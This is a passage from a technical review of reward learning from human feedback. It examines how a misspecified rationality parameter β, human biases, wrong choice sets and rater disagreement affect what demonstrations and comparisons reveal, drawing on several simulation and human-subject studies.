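The first proposition isn't correct as stated, because its proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. Suppose going round the rug is better by one point under one candidate and by two under another. At an assumed β of 1, the answer "round" has a probability of 73% under the first and 88% under the second, so the learner favours the second even when the first is true. The harm is small, since the real gain averages −0.006 bits over the two candidates and the best path is the same under both.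 Confidence also doesn't always rise with the assumed β. In this example, as β̂ → ∞, the probability of "round" approaches 1 under both candidates and the learner returns to even odds. The proof of the second proposition covers only the two extremes, β̂ = 0 and β̂ → ∞.

The simulations support the practical conclusion. In the coloured grid world, Ghosal and colleagues compared a learner that assumed β = 1, one that fitted β, and one that was given the true value. Each received five pieces of feedback. When people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the learner that assumed β = 1 had much higher regret than the other two. When people were more accurate than β = 1 implies, all three had similar regret.

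The fixed assumption produced less accurate weights in the second case. This may be because an underconfident learner averages over many weight vectors, which makes the average shorter than the true vector without necessarily changing its direction. Ghosal and colleagues suggest a different reason, that adding a constant to every reward can leave behaviour unchanged. That is less likely here, because in a grid where reaching the goal ends the episode, a constant per step changes how long the agent should wander.

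Abdulsamad and colleagues give similar advice, based on a worst-case argument. They let an adversary replace the learner's model with any other within a set distance and ask how the learner should update. They conclude that it should raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. The less the learner trusts its model, the smaller the power should be. In the rug example, this is exactly the same as lowering β.

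### Choosing a question and interpreting the answer

Ghosal and colleagues gave some learners the true β only for choosing questions or only for interpreting answers, to separate the effects of a wrong β on the two steps. In the main experiment, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and the assumed β was 1 for all three. Having the true β mattered more for choosing questions. It led the learner to ask for comparisons, and interpreting those with a β of 1 only underestimates their reliability, which does little harm.

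In a second experiment, the assumed β was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. Using the right β to interpret answers mattered more here. The learner mostly asked for demonstrations, the most reliable type, whether it used the assumed β or the true values, but with the assumed β it gave them far too much weight.

The cup example without its cautious options shows both patterns. The table gives the real gain in bits from one query, for the same values of β and without stops.

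| The learner uses the true β for | True β 0.1 (demonstration) and 10 (comparison), assumed 1 | True β 1 (demonstration) and 0.5 (comparison), assumed 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | −0.79 | −5.32 |
| Choosing only | 0.80 | −5.32 |
| Interpreting only | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Both steps | 1.00 | 0.72 |

In the first column, a learner that assumes β = 1 expects 0.72 bits from a demonstration and 0.46 from the best comparison, so it asks for a demonstration even though the comparison would reveal more. When Ghosal and colleagues overestimated every β and made comparisons the most reliable type of feedback, both steps affected the result.

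### Calibration and the scale of the reward

To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues give the person a known reward function, such as points for each tile colour, and ask for feedback that follows it. They then choose the β that makes the person's choices most probable. At that β, the average reward predicted by the Boltzmann rule equals the average the person achieved. If someone picks the better of two options one point apart in 16 of 20 cases, the estimate is ln 4, or about 1.4. With 18 correct choices it is about 2.2, and with 20 no finite value fits best.

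In simulation, with four known rewards and five pieces of feedback for each, the average error in estimating β was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops. These errors are negligible if β is 1, but about half the true value if β is 0.1. The error for comparisons is surprisingly low, because 20 comparisons leave a standard error of about a third of β even with ideal reward gaps. Either the true values in this test were small or the fit used more answers. Ghosal and colleagues also calibrated β for real participants, but they acknowledge that getting people to internalize a given reward function may be difficult outside such experiments.

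Calibration needs a known reward because choices depend only on the product of β and the reward. A highly rational agent playing for low stakes therefore looks the same as an irrational one playing for high stakes (*Blind Inverse Game Theory*, 2025). *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes the scale by requiring the reward weights to be non-negative and add up to one. Choices then determine both the weights and the noise, provided the options differ in enough ways.

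When the scale of the reward is fixed, the fitted β also reflects how much people care. Chan and colleagues give the example of two people with the same β, one of whom values both goals in a grid four times as much as the other and so behaves closer to optimally. Someone who is careless with points in a calibration game may therefore be much more careful in a task that matters to them. The β fitted to the game would then be too low for the task, which is safer than one that is too high.

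The learner can also use a known part of the reward to estimate β. In the house with three rugs, it knows what a second is worth. Suppose the person would give up 6 seconds to avoid a rug and has a β of 0.5 per second. They choose the two-rug route over the three-rug route with odds of 2.7 to 1, and the one-rug route over the two-rug route with odds of 1 to 2.7. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers from the first odds that avoiding a rug is worth 5 seconds, and from the second that it is worth 7. The two estimates agree only if the learner assumes β = 0.5.

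Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with unlimited demonstrations and no fixed scale, a wrong β leaves the learned ranking of policies unchanged, because the learner compensates by scaling the reward up or down. The harm from a wrong β therefore comes from limited data, a fixed scale or a mixture of feedback types. If demonstrations and comparisons have different β but the learner assumes they are equal, the two imply different sizes for the same weights, and no rescaling fits both.

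Skalse and Abate also prove that, even with unlimited data, a learner that is wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about where actions lead, can infer a reward whose optimal behaviour differs from the true reward's. They consider only whether the behaviour is exactly right, so a small error in the discount may still have little effect.

### When people are biased as well as noisy

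A biased person repeats the same mistake, whereas random noise produces errors in all directions. Suppose a nearby reward is worth 1 and a distant one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. A short-sighted person who never considers the distant reward takes the nearby one either way, so the demonstration carries no information. A learner that assumes β = 1 nevertheless becomes 94% sure that the distant reward is worthless. It calculates that its uncertainty has fallen by 0.67 bits, while the real gain is −1.06 bits. Each further demonstration multiplies the odds that the distant reward is worthless by another 15. At an assumed β of 0.2, the real gain from the first demonstration is only −0.03 bits, so a low β can limit the damage from a bias it doesn't describe.

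Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people who had one of three biases. Myopic people discounted future rewards too heavily, people with an extremal bias gave too much weight to the most intense moment of a trajectory, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. All three also chose noisily, with β = 1 relative to their biased view of the task.

Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases. For people who were both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with an assumed β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the true model of the bias. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the experiment can't separate the fitted β from the true model.

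Fitting β didn't help with optimism, because the best value varied more between reward functions and one fitted to a known reward didn't carry over to an unknown one. With extreme optimism, no Boltzmann model resembled the behaviour. Extremely myopic behaviour matched the Boltzmann model closely, but about equally well for all the candidate rewards, so the learner couldn't tell which was true.

Chan and colleagues found that biased people can reveal more than rational ones if the learner knows the bias. They also tested a learner that wrongly treated people with various biases as noisy-rational with β = 10, in random worlds and a driving simulation. Its inferences were so poor that it could have done better by keeping its prior and ignoring the person. This loss was much larger than the differences between biases when the learner modelled each one correctly.

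Setting β to 10 probably makes this result look worse than necessary. Chan and colleagues didn't fit β to the biased behaviour, and in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, assuming a lower β reduced the harm from myopia.

An approximately correct model of the bias recovered much of the loss. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even a learner that confused two kinds of myopia, a steep discount and a fixed planning horizon, could do better than the Boltzmann learner.

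Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that under strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the weights is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Strong log-concavity roughly means that once an action becomes less attractive as a weight rises, it never becomes attractive again as the weight rises further. Without this condition, they can construct a person who is almost identical to the model but leads the learner to a completely wrong reward. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

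### Why comparisons can escape a planning bias

A planning bias, such as too much optimism about where actions lead, distorts demonstrations but need not affect comparisons of finished trajectories, because only demonstrations depend on what the person expects to happen next. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a learner aware of such a bias could switch to feedback that the bias doesn't affect. A learner whose model omits the bias will keep overestimating how many bits demonstrations provide, so it can't tell from that calculation that it should switch.

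Myopia is different because it changes how a person adds up rewards, which people also do when they compare options. In simulated comparisons where people discounted later steps, even a learner with the true model could recover the reward only over a narrow range of discount factors. Fitting β helped a lot within that range but made little difference for myopic stops.

Comparisons also have their own biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* simulates data in which three quarters of the labels favour a response that shows a known error of reasoning. The method uses a language model to estimate how likely each chosen response is to reflect a bias, and lowers β only for the labels that look biased. Lowering β for all the labels would make a learner less sure of the wrong preference without reversing it. Models trained with the method chose biased responses significantly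 less often.

### When the choice set is wrong

Even with the right β and no bias, a learner can misread a demonstration by misjudging the alternatives. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) starts with two equally good paths to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. The Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of one half. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path cuts the probability of going left to a quarter, although the person's situation has hardly changed.

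Their alternative, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by the density of similar trajectories around it:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(β · r(ξ)) / (density of trajectories with features like those of ξ).

If several trajectories are identical, they share the probability of a single option.

Suppose one path goes round the rug and nine nearly identical paths cross it, with β = ln 9 and the usual two candidates. Under LESS, either choice shifts the odds by a factor of 9. Under the Boltzmann rule, going round shifts them by a factor of 41 and going across by a factor of only 2. Bobu and colleagues describe the Boltzmann rule as learning too much from demonstrations in sparse regions and too little from those in dense ones.

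This is only a tendency. Having few neighbours makes a trajectory less likely under every θ, and a factor common to every θ cancels in Bayes' rule. Only the effect of the dense regions on the denominators remains. Suppose there is one path round the left of the rug, one across it and nine round the right. Going left is a sparse choice, but it shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.9 under the Boltzmann rule and 5.2 under LESS. The nine paths on the right are good under the same candidate θ as the left path, so they weaken the evidence.

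Grouping similar options can also change which feedback type reveals most. The cup example has ten interchangeable cautious motions for each direction. Demonstrations become more informative than the best comparison at a β of about 2.0 if people treat every motion as a separate option, but at about 0.8 if they treat each group of ten as one option. With this grouping, a demonstration at β = 1 yields 0.54 bits instead of 0.30, while the best comparison still yields 0.46. A learner that counted all the motions separately would ask for a comparison when a demonstration would reveal more.

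Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction online. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of people went left. In another group, which had one good path on the left and three on the right, 41% went left. The Boltzmann rule predicted 23%, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The second group had 37 people, enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction but not to show that LESS is exactly right. In simulation, each model learned best when people behaved as it assumed, so LESS helps only if people group similar options.

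A larger error is to assume the person chose among options they never had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in a flashy wrapper. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper likes flashy wrappers and high prices.

The experiments used simulated demonstrations in four grids with lava and varied how the assumed choice set differed from the real one. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the real choice set.

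| Assumed choice set | Best option available to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, and the last average reflects a few cases of very high regret, up to 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set. In one case, the person could show only two bad paths and picked the one with slightly less lava. The assumed set also included shorter paths with less lava, which the learner treated as rejected, so it inferred that the person liked both lava and long paths.

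Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring towards a small one. In their example, a person using a joystick can't keep a cup upright and spills most of the coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have done better, it learns to spill. The paper proves that, when choices are error-free, too large a set can make the learner certain of the wrong reward, while with too small a set it at worst learns nothing. Their method therefore compares a demonstration only with noisier or simpler versions of itself.

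The advice conflicts mainly because it rests on different assumptions about what the person can do. In the table, too large a set is harmful on average only when the best option is unavailable to the person. That seems the more likely case for people operating an unfamiliar robot, which favours the smaller set.

A wrong choice set can reverse the ranking by itself. In the eight-route example with β = 4, the learner calculates 2.17 bits for a demonstration and 0.22 for a comparison. If the person knows only four of the routes, chosen at random, half the time they can't demonstrate the right one, and the real gain from the demonstration falls to −0.21 bits. The comparison still provides 0.22 bits, because the learner shows the person both routes.

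## Studies with people: how noisy each kind of feedback is

The ranking of demonstrations and comparisons depends on people's β for each, and the simulations used assumed values. Few researchers have tried to measure β, and the studies that come closest were mostly designed for other purposes.

### Hard demonstrations and easy comparisons

Ghosal and colleagues collected both types of feedback from seven people, aged 21 to 58, in their coloured grid world. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which the screen displayed as points for each tile colour.

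The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard. The game ran at six steps per second, so a 25-step demonstration lasted about four seconds. If a participant didn't press a key in time, the agent kept moving in its last direction. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed each trajectory's path and how many steps it spent on each colour, so participants could calculate which was better.

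For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the participant's feedback on the other four and compared using that value with assuming β = 1. This gave 35 trials. Fitting β helped when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when it chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). With comparisons alone, there was no detectable difference (p = 0.34).

Participants answered comparisons almost perfectly, so β = 1 underestimated their accuracy. The last result is consistent with this, because underestimating accuracy does little harm. The improvement for demonstrations therefore suggests that people steered less accurately than β = 1 implies. The standard errors treat the 35 trials as independent, although each person contributed five. If the significance tests did the same, the evidence for the demonstration result is weaker than it looks.

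The study supports fitting β separately for each type of feedback. It can't show that demonstrations are noisier in general, because the researchers built that difference into the interface. Without the time pressure, participants could have planned a route and followed it one step at a time. Participants also gave all 25 demonstrations first, so they had practised with all five reward functions before comparing any trajectories.

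Late key presses also added some noise that wasn't Boltzmann noise, because someone who pressed a key too late repeated their last move, however bad that move was. These errors are closer to random slips, which don't favour comparisons the way Boltzmann noise does. Ghosal and colleagues don't report the β they fitted for either type, so the study provides no ratio for the crossover calculations.

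### Five demonstrations or a mixture

Bıyık and colleagues studied a case where demonstrations were hard to give because the robot was hard to steer. Fifteen people taught a Fetch robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, which people gave by steering the arm with a keyboard, and the other from one demonstration and 15 comparisons.

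The researchers chose these numbers so that both packages would bring a simulated learner about equally close to the true reward. In simulation, four extra demonstrations were therefore worth about 15 comparisons, or nearly four each.

The mixed package worked better than the other with real people. After watching each robot perform the task three times in a new scene, participants judged that the robot with the mixed package did the task better and preferred that system for future use (p < 0.05 for both). Many had struggled with the controls, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". If the simulated demonstrations came from a planner, as in the researchers' other simulations, they contained no steering errors. The gap in quality between real and simulated feedback was therefore probably larger for demonstrations than for comparisons.

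The study doesn't measure β, though, and the result has other possible explanations. The simulation measured how accurate the learned weights were, while people judged behaviour in a new scene. Learning from five demonstrations often put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test scene, where the block was closer to the robot, the robot didn't try to reach the goal.

If the system with five demonstrations left out the normalising sum Z(θ), that may have inflated the value of staying far from the block. Participants also knew which system had produced each robot, and this may have influenced their ratings.

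Participants didn't find the mixed package easier to use (p = 0.297). The system took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, so participants waited around 11 minutes for the 15 questions.

### Questions that people find easier

In the robot-arm study, the learner chose its comparisons by volume removal, which can favour questions that people can't answer reliably. One participant found the questions hard to understand. In two further studies, Bıyık and colleagues tested whether choosing questions by information gain produces better ones. One study had 15 people in simulated driving and object-tossing tasks, and the other had 12 people and the real arm.

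In each task, people answered 30 questions in random order, half from each method, without knowing which method had chosen each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they were less likely to say about these questions that they couldn't tell the options apart. At the end of the simulated tasks, they saw the best trajectory under each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain.

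These studies measured how easy the questions felt. They could not measure how often people answered wrongly, because participants followed their own preferences and the researchers had no correct answers to check against. Still, the results suggest that an error rate from one set of comparisons may not apply to another. Better questions might also have increased the advantage of the mixed package in the robot-arm study.

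### From agreement to bits

Researchers don't know the true reward when people compare replies from language models, but they often ask several people to judge the same pair. Suppose each rater independently gives the usual answer with probability p. Two raters agree if both give the usual answer or both give the other one, so the agreement rate is

A = p² + (1 − p)²,

and solving for p gives

p = ½ · [1 + √(2A − 1)].

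If raters agree 73% of the time, p is about 0.84. A label then provides at most 1 − h(p) = 0.36 bits, and reaches that maximum only if the learner started from even odds.

This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Agreement of 73% could also mean that everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and answers the rest at random, in which case a label would provide up to 0.46 bits on average. For any mixture of easy and hard pairs, the average limit lies between 1 − h(p), with p calculated from the overall agreement rate A, and 2A − 1, because 1 − h(p) is a convex function of 2A − 1.

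Three recent studies provide agreement rates for this calculation:

- *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, asks experienced professionals to compare pieces of work from their own occupation, such as documents and spreadsheets. They agreed 71% of the time.
- Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Agreement between two experts was 71.4%.
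- *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistent individuals are. Ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of cases.

| Judgements | Agreement | p | Most a label can provide, pairs equally hard (bits) | Same, pairs either clear or random (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
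| *GDPval* | 71% | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Lv and colleagues | 71.4% | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, all pairs | 68% | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| The same, first answer "much better" | 73.9% | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| The same, first answer "slightly better" | 58.6% | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

A typical label in these studies therefore provides at most about a third of a bit, or somewhat more if the pairs vary greatly in difficulty. Even a noisy demonstration can provide more than that. In the eight-route example, someone who takes the right route only 40% of the time provides 0.34 bits.

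But demonstrations usually take longer. According to *GDPval*, professionals need 404 minutes on average to produce such a piece of work and 109 minutes to grade one for the first time. If the learner treated the finished work as a demonstration, the work would need to provide at least 1.2 bits to give as much information per hour of expert time as comparisons do. Nobody has measured how many bits it provides.

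The agreement rate depends on the pairs as well as the raters. Lv and colleagues kept pairs of good reports and left out pairs with an obvious winner. A p of 0.83 implies that βΔ is about 1.6, but agreement alone can't show whether the experts were noisy or the reports were nearly equal.

The final label is a majority vote. If three experts are each right 83% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time and provides 0.60 bits. A learner that saw all three votes would get 0.67 bits, because a unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a split one. Three labels therefore take three times as much work as one and provide about twice as much information.

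The figures from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are less precise. With 75 repeated judgements, the 95% range for the overall agreement rate is about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to 0.10 to 0.47 bits per judgement. The researchers trained and tested their model only on "much better" labels because people were more consistent about them. Among the repeated pairs, keeping only those labels would discard 39% of the labels but less than a fifth of the information.

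Ties complicate the calculation, because the formula for A allows only two answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people could also answer "about the same", and someone who did so the second time no longer preferred the same reply. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie while the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. Counting a tie against a preference as a full disagreement therefore makes people look noisier than they are.

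### When raters want different things

The calculation also assumes that raters share a reward function and disagree only by mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections of human judgements about language-model replies. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, leaving out pairs where all the preferences were slight.

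The researchers then looked for the causes by hand. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Length was the most common, a factor in 38% of disagreements in one collection and 44% in the other. For example, raters disagreed about whether a 53-word or a 356-word reply better answered a question about whether to give a gold or silver necklace as a gift. Errors in the replies were a factor in only 14% and 24%.

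Suppose 84% of people always prefer the short answer and 16% always prefer the long one. Two random people then agree 73% of the time. They would agree at the same rate if everyone preferred the short answer but chose the long one by mistake 16% of the time.

| | Shared preference, noisy answers | Different preferences, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 73% | 73% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 73% | 100% |
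| First answer's information about that person, from even odds (bits) | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Added by asking the same person again (bits) | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Treating differences of opinion as noise makes a learner underestimate by almost two thirds how much each answer reveals about the preferences of the person who gave it. If the learner fits a single reward function for everyone, more labels will make it more certain of what the majority prefers, but 16% of people will still want something else. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score one reply above the other by about as much when people disagree as when they agree. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards for each reply were better at recognising these disagreements.

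Agreement can also make labels look more informative than they are, because p is the probability that a rater gives the usual answer, which may be wrong. If every rater misses the same error, the formula gives a full bit even though the label is wrong.

Asking the same person twice helps separate noise from differences of opinion. Differences between people can't explain why consistency was only 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, so individuals can be quite noisy even when they judge replies to their own questions. That rate is slightly lower than the agreement between different experts in the other two studies, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

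### β for each type of feedback

No published study seems to have measured β for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections in the same people and the same task. Ghosal and colleagues come closest, covering two of the three types. Recent research on combining feedback types still either analyses error-free feedback, as in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, or simulates the noise. Metz and colleagues call their own noise model for demonstrations simplistic and encourage research on more realistic ones.

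Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimated β for two types of feedback. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The learner estimated θ and β together, with the length of θ fixed at 1.

When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from a laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations each gave a high β when analyzed alone. For one good demonstration, the most likely β was 100, the highest candidate value. For all 12 together, it was only about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop. A single β for a group can therefore hide large differences between demonstrations.

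The inferred β can be low even when people are careful, if the robot's reward function doesn't match what they are trying to do. The learner inferred the lowest values of β when the same participants kept the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that the robot's features didn't include. It also underestimated people's accuracy when they tried to keep the cup close to the table. The reward added up the cup's distance from the table at every step, so the best path went straight down and then along the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seems a sensible way to move a cup of coffee.

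For corrections, Bobu and colleagues recruited another 12 people and used a different estimate. They compared each push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the robot's features in the same way:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)],

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push and λ is the cost of effort. The more effort a push wastes, the lower the estimate. Pushes that corrected a feature the robot knew about had significantly higher estimates than pushes meant for a feature it didn't know (p = 0.0017).

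In a further study with 12 people, a robot that learned less from pushes with a low estimated β had lower regret when people were correcting an unknown feature, and did no worse when they were correcting a known one. The estimates are therefore useful for deciding which corrections to trust, but they can't rank corrections against demonstrations, because β measures wasted effort for corrections and lost reward for demonstrations. The researchers didn't collect any comparisons.

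A direct measurement would require the same people to give each type of feedback for the same known rewards, in random order and through an ordinary interface. In the high-noise limit, the best comparison always reveals more than a demonstration if β for comparisons is at least 1.42 times β for demonstrations. Distinguishing that ratio from 1 by two standard errors would take only about 150 comparisons with ideal reward gaps, plus enough demonstrations to estimate their β equally precisely.

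The seven participants in the study by Ghosal and colleagues gave 175 examples of each kind of feedback. A study of that size might be enough to estimate β for one task if the participants were about equally noisy and the comparisons were hard enough to cause some mistakes. Without any mistakes, β has no finite estimate.
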